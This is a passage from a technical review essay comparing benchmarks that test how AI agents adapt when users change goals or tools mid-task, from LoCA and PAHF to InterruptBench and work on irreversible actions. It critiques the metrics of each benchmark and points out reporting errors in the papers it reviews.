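If a user tells an agent while ordering lunch that they have become vegetarian, the agent should also change the weekly grocery order and the restaurant it suggests for Friday, even if the user has not corrected it on either. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test measures a similar ability in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to collect rewards. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, which uses a small world with two exits on opposite sides.

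In the first phase, exit 1 pays 4 and exit 2 pays 2, so the agent learns to head for exit 1 from almost everywhere. In the second phase, exit 1 pays only 1. The agent now starts close to exit 1, beyond a one-way passage, and can't leave that area. It can learn that exit 1 has become less valuable but gets no practice in walking to exit 2. In the third phase, it can learn in the whole world again. At regular intervals, the tester stops training, starts the agent near the middle and records the fraction of attempts, $f_i$, in which it reaches exit 2 in time. The score is

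$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_{i}(1-f_i)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that heads for exit 2 from the start of the third phase has a regret of zero.

A method that learned a model of the world and planned fully with it had a LoCA regret of exactly zero. When van Seijen and colleagues reduced its learning rate tenfold, its regret from learning the second task from scratch rose from about 7,300 steps to 78,800, but its LoCA regret stayed at zero. Sarsa and Q-learning, which learn without such a model, had LoCA regrets of about 14,900 and 39,500. The test therefore separates how quickly an agent learns from how widely it applies what it has learned.

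A score above zero is less informative. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) points out that most methods can adapt in the third phase, where they see the whole world again, and that many techniques can speed this up. The distinctive ability is changing behavior everywhere after seeing evidence in one place. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) therefore uses a simplified version of the test, which drops the third phase and evaluates the agent during the second, without telling it that anything has changed.

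### The four phases of PAHF

Liang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, applied a phased protocol to agents that keep notes on their users. They published it in February 2026 as part of Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF), a framework in which an agent can ask questions before acting and learn from corrections afterwards.

The protocol includes household and shopping tasks. In the household tasks, an agent serves 40 simulated users and chooses among four options when deciding, for example, which drink to fetch or where to put something away. Each user has preferences in nine categories, with exceptions that depend on the situation. In the shopping tasks, an agent serves 20 simulated users and either buys one of three products or buys nothing. A product is acceptable only if all its listed features are acceptable to the user, and the wrong options often combine features the user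 loves with one that rules the product out.

The test has four phases, each with 30 scenarios per household user and 45 per shopper:

1. The agent starts with an empty memory and goes through the scenarios several times, with feedback.
2. The agent faces new requests and scenes from the same users. It gets no feedback and has to rely on its notes.
3. Each user gets a new persona, and the agent goes through the scenarios from Phase 1 again. The requests and options are the same, but the right answers have changed.
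4. The agent takes a second test without feedback, now with the new personas.

Suppose Avery's favorite drink is herbal tea. In Phase 1, the agent has no notes on Avery, so it asks which drink to bring and writes down the answer. In Phase 2, Avery asks for their favorite drink in a slightly different scene, and the agent should bring tea without asking. In Phase 3, Avery has switched to coffee. If the agent brings tea, it can receive a correction, and Phase 4 tests whether it has replaced its note.

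Liang and colleagues compared four agents, using GPT-4o to run the agents and simulate the users. One agent had no lasting memory. The other three did, and could learn from questions before acting, corrections after acting, or both. They could ask at most one question per task, which is a tight limit in shopping, where a product usually has three relevant features.

Liang and colleagues mainly measure the success rate. They also record the share of tasks that involved any feedback, and the average error rate over all passes through the scenarios so far. An agent that fails 80%, 40% and 30% of tasks on three successive passes has an average error rate of 50%, so the average still reflects early errors after the agent has improved.

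These are the success rates in the two test phases, each with a reported margin of at most 1.7 points:

| Agent | Household, Phase 2 | Household, Phase 4 | Shopping, Phase 2 | Shopping, Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

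The paper's text gives 67.9% and 70.5% as the Phase 4 results for the household tasks, but its table shows that those are the Phase 2 results. The correct Phase 4 figures are 68.3% and 68.8%. The error doesn't affect the main finding, but it makes the benefit of asking questions after the change look larger than it was. The agent with both kinds of feedback was only half a percentage point ahead of the one with corrections alone.

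### Why a confident memory stops the questions

On household tasks, success with questions alone fell from 54.1% to 35.7%, because the agent searches its notes first and asks only if the request is still ambiguous. In Phase 3, it finds a note that Avery prefers herbal tea, so it brings tea and never learns about the coffee. An agent that learned preferences better in Phase 1 therefore has a reason to ask less often in Phase 3.

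Despite this result, questions may be useful after a goal change. Liang and colleagues did not test an agent that sometimes checks old notes, for example by asking whether Avery still prefers tea. The questions-only agent also receives no complaint when it brings the wrong drink, whereas many real users would say something.

The corrections, on the other hand, may be unusually helpful. In the paper's sample runs, Avery doesn't mention the change until the agent's first error, then explains that coffee has replaced herbal tea as the favorite. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out whether Avery's taste has changed for good or Avery just wants coffee today.

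The household result held up when Liang and colleagues varied the setup. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the score with questions alone fell from 52.8% to 35.1%, and the score with corrections alone fell from 81.3% to 77.1%. With GPT-4.1 playing the users instead, the score with questions alone fell further, from 57.8% to 30.4%. Changing the software that stored the notes made little difference.

### Whether the two tests are equally hard

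The agent without memory succeeded on 32.3% of household tasks in Phase 2 and 44.8% in Phase 4. It could not learn anything between the two phases, so the second test must have been easier to guess. This is possibly because Liang and colleagues gave the original users unconventional tastes, so that agents could not guess them using common sense, and then reversed those tastes. For example, a user named Alex originally wanted herbal tea when drowsy but later wanted an energy drink, which is the more obvious guess.

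This makes recovery look more complete than it was. The agent using corrections alone scored 67.9% before the change and 68.3% after it, but its lead over the agent without memory shrank from 35.6 points to 23.5. Its memory closed 53% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score before the change, and only 43% afterwards.

Even this adjustment is rough. In the shopping results, the agent without memory scored about the same in both tests, but every agent with memory improved by more than 20 points. In the repeat with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the score without memory fell from 24.6% to 14.9%, while the score with corrections alone rose from 36.0% to 66.6%. The new preferences may have been easier to learn without being easier to guess, or the agents may have benefited from a second round of shopping practice.

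Two further runs, which Liang and colleagues do not report, would help to settle this. In a clean condition, an agent with an empty memory would learn the new personas from the start. If it also reached about 67% in shopping, the new personas would explain the improvement. In a no-change control, the users would keep their original personas through Phases 3 and 4, which would show how much the agent gains from practice alone.

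### How many preferences survive the swap

The persona swap changes many preferences. In the household tasks, Liang and colleagues reversed the reasoning behind each user's preferences one by one. For example, a user who stored things on high shelves for hygiene now wants them on low shelves for easy access. In the shopping tasks, they reshuffled the preferred, acceptable and disliked options for every feature of every product. Some options may have kept their old status by chance, but the researchers neither count these nor score them separately.

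PAHF therefore tests a nearly full change in preferences, and it cannot measure retention. An agent that deleted all its notes on a user after the first correction would lose almost nothing useful, and might do better than one that revised them carefully.

Unlike LoCA, the swap is also a weak test of whether an agent applies a correction beyond the case in which it received it. Phase 4 uses new requests and scenes, so the agent has to generalize to some extent. But in Phase 3 it can make errors on every kind of preference, so it doesn't have to infer one change from another.

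### When the reliable tool changes

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts card sorting to agents and adds the control that PAHF lacks. The user's goal stays the same, but the tools that work change. In each of 90 turns, a user asks the agent to arrange a meeting. The agent has three groups of five calendar tools that all appear to do the same job, but only one group works at any time. The other tools return only a failure message, and the agent gets no warning when the working group changes.

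Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three ways. In the reversal branch, group A starts working again. In the novel-target branch, group C works for the first time. In the no-change control, group B continues to work. After 25 more turns, the reversal and novel-target branches each split again in the same three ways. This gives nine endpoints, three at turn 65 and six at turn 90.

 

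Branching has two advantages over separate runs. Each pair of branches has an identical history up to the split, so a difference in average behavior afterwards comes from the change rather than from earlier chance differences. Branching also takes fewer turns, with 265 for one full tree compared with 605 for running each path from the beginning.

Ye scores how well an agent concentrates on the working group. For each period after a change, $s_k$ is the share of the agent's calendar calls that go to that group. The overall score multiplies these shares:

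$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k.$$

If an agent makes half its calls to the right group after one change and a quarter after the next, it scores 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.13. The score tends to fall with each added change even if the agent gets no worse, so scores can be compared fairly only at the same endpoint.

These are the results for turns 41 to 65, averaged over 16 runs per model. A turn counts as completed if the agent calls at least one working calendar tool, uses the supporting tools the task requires, and takes no forbidden action.

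| Model | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed, novel target | Calls to working group, no change | Calls to working group, novel target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 52% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 86% | 40% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 40% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 70% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 completed 87% of turns with the novel target, though it gave that target only a quarter of its calls. On about half the turns, it called tools from all three groups and so found the one that worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro concentrated its calls more and had a much higher Φ (0.38 against 0.14), but on about a third of turns it called no tools from the group that worked. The two models therefore rank in opposite orders by completion and by Φ.

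The control shows how much of this behavior the change caused. GPT-5.5 made only about half its calls to the working group even when nothing changed, so part of its low score reflects a general tendency to try several tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed 20% of turns without a change, so the change doesn't account for all the failures behind its 39% completion rate with the novel target.

Calling every tool is a reasonable precaution if the calls are harmless and use few resources, though it adds delay. It works less well when the user's goal has changed. An agent can query three calendars and use whichever responds, but it shouldn't book both the old flight and the new one. Completion rates in this test may therefore overstate how well the same agents would handle a goal change.

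### Telling persistence from never having learned

An agent that returns to group B after C takes over may be persisting with an old habit, or it may never have settled on B. To separate these cases, Ye counts an agent as having acquired B if at least 80% of its calls in the last five turns before the change went there. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met this standard in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 10. In those runs, when the agents missed the working group after the change, they returned to B 100% and 93% of the time, respectively, which is clear perseveration.

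MiMo-V2.5 met the standard in only two runs, so its failures mostly reflect difficulty settling on any group. GPT-5.5 also met it in only two runs, but because it used B alongside other groups, and it still completed most turns. In a smaller test of six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly with the novel target, completing 99% of turns while making 34% of its calls to that target.

### What an instruction can change

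Ye also added an instruction to stay with the tool that worked most recently, switch to another group as soon as it fails, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. This is close to the best strategy for card sorting. With this instruction, GPT-5.5's Φ, averaged over all nine endpoints, rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. Both models stopped missing the working group with the novel target. MiMo-V2.5's Φ rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 0.25 to 0.32.

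So the two stronger models could follow the right strategy but did not adopt it by default. Clearer error messages did not have the same effect as the instruction. When failed tools returned a message that they were temporarily unavailable, Φ on one path with three changes went from 0.06 to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.36 to 0.34 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though these comparisons rest on as few as four runs.

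The wording of the tool descriptions also mattered. In a separate test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn when they were described as parts of one service, but an average of only 1.15 when they were described as rival providers. A tester who changes the wording between two runs could therefore mistake its effect for a difference in adaptability.

The same branching would fill most of the gaps in PAHF. After Phase 2, a tester could copy each agent's notes and run Phases 3 and 4 three times, once with the full persona swap, once with a change to a single category, and once with no change. A fourth agent with an empty memory could learn the new personas from scratch. Copying the notes takes almost no effort, but each extra household branch adds 1,200 test scenarios and at least as many learning scenarios.

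## Goals that change in the middle of a task

PAHF's simulated users change their preferences between tasks, when the agent has no work in progress. If a goal changes in the middle of a task, the agent may already have filled in a form, sent a message or paid for something. It then has to work out which steps still help and which to undo, and it may not be able to undo all of them.

### Customers who move on to another request

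In October 2025, Rana and colleagues published AgentChangeBench, a set of 315 customer-service tasks: 50 in banking, 100 in air travel and 165 in retail. They made about half of them, the "old" airline and retail tasks, by adding sequences of goals to tasks from an earlier benchmark, τ²-bench. They wrote the "new" tasks themselves, partly with the help of a language model.

Each task has an ordered list of goals, such as authentication, then transactions, then a dispute. A user simulator works through the list, which the agent cannot see. The simulator moves to the next goal after four turns on the current one, after the agent gives useful help, or when the agent asks whether it can do anything else. The simulator plays one of five personas, who differ in patience, expertise and trust. A hurried business customer might introduce the next request with "while we're at it", and a nervous one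 with "oh no, I just realized".

Many of these changes are easier to handle than a change of mind. A customer who has looked through recent transactions and now wants to dispute one has not withdrawn the earlier request, so the agent has nothing to undo. In the paper's sample run, the customer asks in the opening message for the agent to unlock a card and dispute a charge, so the second goal is hardly a change. Rana and colleagues also acknowledge not testing silent changes.

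Their main measure, Goal-Shift Recovery Time, consists of three numbers. If the customer introduces a new goal at turn $\tau$, then

$$\mathrm{ack} = t_{\mathrm{ack}}-\tau, \qquad \mathrm{tool} = t_{\mathrm{tool}}-\tau, \qquad \mathrm{outcome} = t_{\mathrm{outcome}}-\tau.$$

Here $t_{\mathrm{ack}}$ is the first turn after the goal changes in which the agent acknowledges the new goal or starts working towards it, $t_{\mathrm{tool}}$ is the first in which it calls a relevant tool, and $t_{\mathrm{outcome}}$ is the first in which the evaluator marks the goal as achieved. If the customer changes the goal at turn 10, and the agent acknowledges the change at turn 12, calls a relevant tool at turn 13 and achieves the goal at turn 15, the result is (2, 3, 5). An agent with a result of (1, 2, 9) would respond to the change sooner but take longer to achieve the new goal.

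An event that never happens counts as infinitely late. This keeps failures in the data, which avoids the bias from dropping censored recovery times. However, Rana and colleagues publish very few recovery times. Their tables contain only recovery rates, and the one chart of recovery times, measured in turns, cites those tables as its source.

### Recovery without success

An agent counts as having recovered from a change if it acknowledges the new goal at any later point and does not transfer the customer to a human. It doesn't have to call a relevant tool or achieve the goal. For example, if a customer asks for a refund and the agent replies that it will be happy to help, the agent counts as having recovered, even if it spends the rest of the conversation looking up the same order.

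Rana and colleagues measure success separately, with a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{TSR} = 0.25\,C + 0.45\,A + 0.30\,N.$$

$C$ is the share of required information that the agent gave the customer, $A$ is its score for the required actions, and $N$ is its score on statements about its conduct, such as "the agent verified the customer's identity before unlocking a card." The combined score is called the task success rate, but it gives partial credit, so 50% does not mean the agent completed half its tasks. On some of the new task sets, this score stayed between 40% and 60% while a stricter measure, which requires complete success in repeated runs, fell to zero.

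They also count redundant tool calls. A call is redundant if it exactly repeats another within three turns, or if it exceeds a limit of two calls to the same function in a batch. These are the results for the new tasks, from the paper's appendix:

| Tasks and model | Task success | Changes found | Recovered | Transferred to a human | Redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 59.5% | 90 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 13.5% |
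| Airline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.9% | 101 | 79.2% | 19.8% | 24.1% |
| Airline, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | – | – | – | 17.6% |
| Retail, GPT-4o | 50.7% | 50 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 89.1% |
| Retail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.6% | 134 | 91.8% | 6.7% | 75.9% |
| Retail, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3% | 71 | 53.5% | 45.1% | 66.5% |

On the retail tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 88.0% of goal changes, but its task success was only 50.7% and 89.1% of its tool calls were redundant. The recovery rate alone overstates how well GPT-4o handled the changes, because the agent acknowledged new requests but kept repeating itself and often failed to deliver what the customer needed.

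The recovery and transfer columns add up to between 96% and 100% for all 14 combinations of model and task set with published figures, including the old tasks. Agents therefore acknowledged nearly every change that did not end in a transfer, and the recovery rate is almost the same as the share of changes without a transfer. An acknowledgment counts however late it comes, so lateness cannot lower this rate. This contradicts Rana and colleagues' explanation that Gemini recovers poorly on airline tasks because it detects changes late and follows its old plan for several turns.

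Transferring the customer to a human can also be the right decision. In the sample run, the tool for filing a dispute returns an error, and the customer then asks about wire transfer limits, which the agent cannot look up, so it transfers the customer to a human. Under the rule, this counts against recovery, although the agent had responded to each request and a human could do more.

Another difficulty is that a language model judge identifies the changes by reading the finished conversations. It found 50 changes in GPT-4o's conversations on the new retail tasks and 134 in Claude's, though the scripts were the same. The judge may have missed some changes, and some conversations may have ended before the customer reached the next goal. For example, if an agent transfers the customer during the first goal, the customer never raises the second, so the failure removes a change from the count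 instead of lowering the recovery rate. The percentages for different models therefore cover different sets of changes.

### What redundant calls can show

Of GPT-4o's 663 calls on the new retail tasks, 383 repeated a recent call exactly and 208 exceeded the batch limit. The exact repeats suggest that the agent lost track of what it had already looked up. The calls over the batch limit are harder to interpret, because a customer with three orders may need three lookups, and the third would count as redundant.

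The benchmark also doesn't measure how many of these calls the goal changes caused. Redundancy was high for all three models on retail tasks, at 65% to 89% across the old and new tasks, and lower on airline tasks, at 14% to 37%. This difference could come from the tools and tasks in each field. A control without goal changes would help settle this, but the paper has none. Rana and colleagues list a comparison of clean and shifted conditions among their measures but don't publish its results.

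The same caution applies to the paper's explanation of GPT-4o's weak communication. GPT-4o gave customers only 11.4% of the required information on the new retail tasks, which the paper attributes to constant requests for confirmation. But Gemini and Claude also scored below 15% on these tasks, and all three models had scored between 58% and 79% on the old retail tasks. A drop this large in every model may have more to do with the new tasks or how they are scored than with GPT-4o's requests for confirmation.

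### Errors in the headline results

In their abstract, Rana and colleagues contrast GPT-4o's 92.2% recovery on airline changes with 48.6% for Gemini. The first figure appears in their appendix, but the second does not. They left Gemini's recovery on the new airline tasks blank because they lacked the credits to assess it. On the old airline tasks, Gemini recovered from 32.1% of only 28 changes. Gemini may well have been worse than GPT-4o, but the 48.6% figure does not reliably show by how much.

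In Rana and colleagues' main text, the row for Claude on "new" retail tasks repeats its results on the old ones: 79.57% task success, 89.5% recovery and 65.38% redundancy. The appendix gives the new-task results as 61.58%, 91.8% and 75.85%. The mistake hides an 18-point drop in Claude's task success on the new tasks and makes its lead over GPT-4o on those tasks appear to be 29 points instead of 11. Claude's recovery rate was slightly higher on the new tasks even though its task success was lower, which again shows how little the recovery rate depends on task success.

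The results for the five personas also conflict. For the most difficult customer, the recovery rate is 58.5% in a table and 79.3% in the text, so readers cannot tell from the paper which kinds of user make recovery hardest.

### A prompt response may not last

DynaRev, which was published a year later and used newer models, provides better evidence on how well an agent's early response predicts its success. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether an agent's first three actions after a revision were consistent with the new goal. They then checked how many of the revision's requirements the agent had met by the end.

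All five models responded appropriately about two-thirds of the time (66.8% to 69.4%). When Claude Opus 5.5 responded appropriately, it met 67.7% of the revised requirements, compared with 62.8% when it did not. The difference was 12 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and between 2 and 4 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. An agent could start correctly and still fail later. In one type of failure, the agent correctly worked out that a condition now allowed a cheaper option but then chose a more expensive one.

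Voice agents show a similar gap when a user interrupts them without changing the goal. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), Gemini resumed 90% of its reports after a pause but had an information omission rate of 43%.

A low rate of appropriate early responses may also partly reflect a flaw in the measure. If an agent needs four actions to get back to a search form, it will not have changed the search after three. Acknowledgment and early action therefore help show where a recovery failed, but only the outcome shows whether the agent recovered.

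### Interrupting a task on a website

InterruptBench, which Zou and colleagues published in April 2026, scores agents by that outcome. It uses 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, a benchmark with working copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map service. Software checks whether the agent has produced the right answer or put the site into the right state.

Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task in three ways, and Zou and colleagues reviewed the results by hand:

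- For an addition, the first request leaves out a detail, which the user supplies later.
- For a revision, the first request contains a wrong detail, which the user corrects.
- For a retraction, the first request includes an extra requirement, which the user withdraws.

In each case, the first request and the interruption together make up the original task, so the original check still works. In two of the three cases, the simulated user arguably wanted the same thing throughout but expressed it badly at first. The agent still has the same problem as after a real goal change, because it has started working from an instruction that no longer holds.

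To time the interruption, Zou and colleagues first let the agent carry out the initial request and count its actions. They replay the run, stop it 60% of the way through and deliver the user's new message. If the first run took 20 actions, for example, the message arrives after the twelfth. They then calculate

$$\mathrm{SR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\tau_i \le k],$$

where $\tau_i$ is the number of actions from the interruption to success in task $i$, and $N$ is the number of tasks. $\mathrm{SR}(k)$ is therefore the share of all tasks that the agent completes within $k$ further actions. Tasks it never completes stay in the denominator, so the measure avoids the main weakness of AgentChangeBench's recovery rate.

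Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, like Claude Opus 4.5, made most of their gains within about ten actions. Between the tenth and thirtieth actions after an addition, Sonnet went from 40% to 44% and Haiku from 33% to 38%. More time would have helped these agents with few of the remaining tasks.

### What the missing clean condition leaves open

Each interrupted run has a matching baseline in which the agent never receives the user's second message, although the test still grades it against the final goal. Zou and colleagues report how many tasks the agent completed in both runs, in neither, or in only one. Adding up these counts gives the following success rates, with the baseline first and the interrupted run second:

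| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

(The captions in the paper's appendix swap the two kinds of run for revisions and retractions. Taken literally, they would mean that a correction made agents fail almost everywhere, which contradicts the success curves.)

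The baseline shows how much the new information helped, but measuring the harm from receiving it late would require a clean condition, in which the agent has the full request from the start. Opus failed 45% of the tasks after an addition, but some of them may have been too hard for it even in that condition. Each task was originally a complete request, so Zou and colleagues could have run that version too. The weaker models' failures are even harder to interpret, because Mistral's 22% could reflect either poor recovery or poor performance on web tasks in general.

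The retraction column also points to a problem with the tasks. Zou and colleagues required every interruption to be essential, meaning that the right answer should differ without it. Yet Opus completed 50 of the 165 retraction tasks without learning that the user had dropped a requirement, so either the extra requirement made no difference to the answer or the agent ignored it. Those tasks are therefore poor measures of recovery, and they inflate the success rate after a retraction. Of the tasks that Opus failed in the baseline, it completed 53% after a revision, 49% after an addition and 36% after a retraction, although the remaining retraction tasks may also have been harder.

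### The cost of an interruption

Zou and colleagues compare the two runs by how many actions the agent takes and how many tokens (short pieces of text) it generates. After an addition, the average number of actions barely changed, ranging from about one fewer for Opus to 0.8 more for Sonnet. The increase in tokens varied much more, from 38 for Qwen3 to 1,699 for Haiku. The agents seem to have spent their extra effort on deliberation. Much of it was wasted. In the 99 tasks that Haiku failed both with and without the interruption, it generated an average of 2,624 additional tokens.

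When agents succeeded only because of the interruption, the change in how many actions they needed was similar across models. In the 52 such tasks, Haiku needed 2.3 fewer actions than in the baseline, close to Opus's 2.2 fewer. Five of the six models needed fewer actions in these tasks, so strong and weak models differed mainly in how often they recovered. The paper's text says that Haiku needed 6.7 more actions in these cases, but that figure is for the three tasks where the interruption turned success into failure.

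Even these savings depend on what the baseline agent was doing. Opus averaged 12 actions after a retraction, compared with 20 in the baseline, because the baseline agent was still trying to satisfy a requirement that the user had withdrawn. Measuring the extra work caused by changing course would again require a clean condition.

### Progress that remains usable

According to Zou and colleagues, the interruptions in InterruptBench add information without invalidating the agent's progress. This makes the runs easier to compare but limits the test to milder changes, so it cannot show whether an agent would cancel an order that the user no longer wants.

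Their case study shows that agents still struggle. A user asks how much longer it takes to walk to Carnegie Mellon University than to drive. After the agent enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and requests a route, the user changes the starting point to Randyland, a local museum. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changes the field, recalculates the route and answers. IntentFlux, the benchmark in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tests specifically for traces of replaced requirements, such as the old starting point here.

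Zou and colleagues also interrupted some runs up to three times, mixing the three kinds of message. Opus completed 5% of tasks with no interruptions, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. The initial request contained several gaps or mistakes and each message fixed one, so the agent had all the necessary information only after the last message. The increase therefore doesn't show that agents cope better when users change their minds more often. Opus completed 52% to 55% of tasks in the separate tests with a single message, compared with 42% after three messages here, which suggests that repeated changes make recovery harder, though the requests were not the same.

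### When to interrupt

The later the interruption, the more work the agent has done and may need to revise. When Zou and colleagues moved the interruption from 20% of the run to 80%, success rose from 47% to 57% for Opus and fell from 47% to 42% for Sonnet. They conclude that smaller models are worse at repairing unfinished work. The data are too weak to support this, because the results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every site at three of the four interruption points, which is almost certainly a copying error.

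Interrupting every agent at 60% can also catch them at different stages of the task. One agent may use most of its actions to find the right page, while another finds it immediately and spends its time comparing results. DynaRev therefore ties each revision to a milestone that every successful run has to reach, such as seeing the first search results. Zhang and colleagues found that the first milestone came 57% of the way through a run on average, close to InterruptBench's 60%, but with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points. On a typical task, the earliest and latest agents reached the milestone 36 percentage points apart.

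Milestones make comparisons between agents fairer, but a language model has to recognize when an agent reaches one. Two people checked 30 cases, and one judged the timing correct in 90% of them, the other in 77%. Fixed percentages don't require this judgment, so they are still convenient for comparing versions of the same agent on the same task, provided its runs don't vary much.

For 30 tasks in which users only add requirements, DynaRev also includes the clean condition that InterruptBench lacks, with all the requirements given at the start. Each of the five models did every task once in this condition and once with some of the requirements arriving later. Late delivery raised the score in 32% of the 150 pairs, lowered it in 28% and made no difference in 40%. With late delivery, Claude Opus 5.5 did worse in 14 tasks and better in 5, while GPT-6.1 Sol did worse in 9 and better in 15.

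An agent can do better when it learns the goal late. One likely reason is that the user has divided a long request into manageable steps. But later requirements can also force the agent to repeat work or use up its budget of actions, and the balance between benefit and harm seems to vary by model. A clean run is therefore a useful reference for measuring recovery from an addition, but an agent can outperform it.

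### Actions that are hard to undo

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study changes that conflict with something the agent has already done. They sort an agent's actions into four classes by what it would take to reverse them:

| Class | Example | If the action conflicts with the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Creating a file | The agent can undo it exactly |
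| Compensable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | The agent can send a correction, or cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | Making a payment that has settled | No adequate remedy exists |

The central claim follows from these definitions. Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new goal, someone has to spend time or money putting it right. Once it has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the new goal, it can no longer satisfy that goal in full. A better model can choose the remedy that takes the least time or money, but it cannot undo an irreversible action such as sending an email.

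Zhai and colleagues also propose a way to decide how much work to discard. The agent checks its past actions in order for the first compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new instruction. It keeps everything before that point, undoes or compensates for what came after, and replans from there. They prove that this minimizes the combined penalty for compensation and lost work, assuming that both penalties grow the further back the agent goes.

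The proof covers only strategies that go back to a single point. Suppose an agent sends invitations for an indoor dinner and then books a photographer, and the user decides to hold the dinner outdoors. Going back to the invitations would also cancel the photographer, whom the user still wants. An agent that corrected the invitations and kept the photographer would do better.

### Testing contradictory instructions

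Zhai and colleagues tested the method in April 2026 with StreamBench, which provides simulated tools for planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. Each task takes 12 to 15 steps. The first eight only gather information or create drafts, and the ninth has an outside effect, such as sending a proposal. Immediately afterwards, the user gives an instruction that contradicts that step. For example, the user may ask for an outdoor barbecue just after the agent has proposed an indoor dinner.

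The main experiment consisted of 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3. Another instance of a DeepSeek model scored each result from 1 to 5, after checking the contents of the emails, bookings and payments as well as the agent's own account of what it had done. The main strategies achieved these results:

| Strategy | Quality | Earlier steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Know the new instruction from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
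| Go back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the new instruction | 1.99 | 0 |

In the first row, the model knew the goal from the start, and it scored more than half a point higher than the same model did with the best recovery strategies. Going back to the first conflict worked about as well as restarting and discarded less than a tenth as many steps. But the timing of the instruction almost guarantees this advantage, because the instruction arrives after only one conflicting action. Going back also used more tokens overall than restarting (137,000 compared with 117,000), even though it preserved earlier steps.

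The benefit of going back varied with the kind of change. When the user added something, continuing without undoing anything worked as well as going back, with scores of 3.63 and 3.60. When the user imposed a new restriction, such as a lower budget, continuing scored 1.92 and going back scored 2.72. Cancellations left the largest gap between knowing from the start, which scored 4.94, and finding out late, which scored 2.94. An agent that finds out late has to repair the effects of actions it could otherwise have skipped.

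With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, going back scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the instruction (2.08), while restarting scored 2.48. A weaker agent may be unable to form a good new plan in the middle of a task, even when software has found the conflict for it.

### When fewer tools are reversible

Zhai and colleagues also varied the share of tools that either change nothing or allow the agent to undo their effects exactly. These are the quality scores at each level:

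| Strategy | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know from the start | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.52 | 3.36 |
| Go back to the first conflict | 3.70 | 3.06 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.93 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Continue without undoing | 3.70 | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.92 |

When every action was reversible, the agent scored as well after restarting as it did in the clean condition. When only 75% of tools were reversible, it scored 0.76 points below the clean condition. This fits the theory that irreversible effects limit recovery.

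However, the data do not show difficulty increasing steadily as the share of reversible tools fell. When the agent went back to the first conflict, the shortfall was 0.19 points with 100% of tools reversible, 0.77 at 75%, 0.68 at 50% and 0.44 at 25%. The paper's text gives the last figure as 0.87, which would support a steady trend but does not match the table. The clean condition also became harder as the share fell, so part of the decline in the other rows is unrelated to recovery. When all the tools were reversible, the agent had no hard-to-undo action for the new instruction to contradict, so the 100% condition removed much of the conflict as well as the obstacle to resolving it.

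At 50% and 25%, continuing without undoing anything did at least as well as going back. The averages across the four levels also don't match the overall results. Continuing averages 3.09 and going back 3.13, a much smaller gap than between the 2.78 and 3.07 in the main comparison, although Zhai and colleagues describe the runs as balanced. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that late changes hurt performance than that their method reduces the harm.

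The share of reversible tools is only a rough guide to risk, because it reflects which tools the agent has and not how it uses them. An agent with ten tools might read fifty pages and send one email. Recovery then depends on whether the user's new goal conflicts with that email.

### Keeping work instead of starting again

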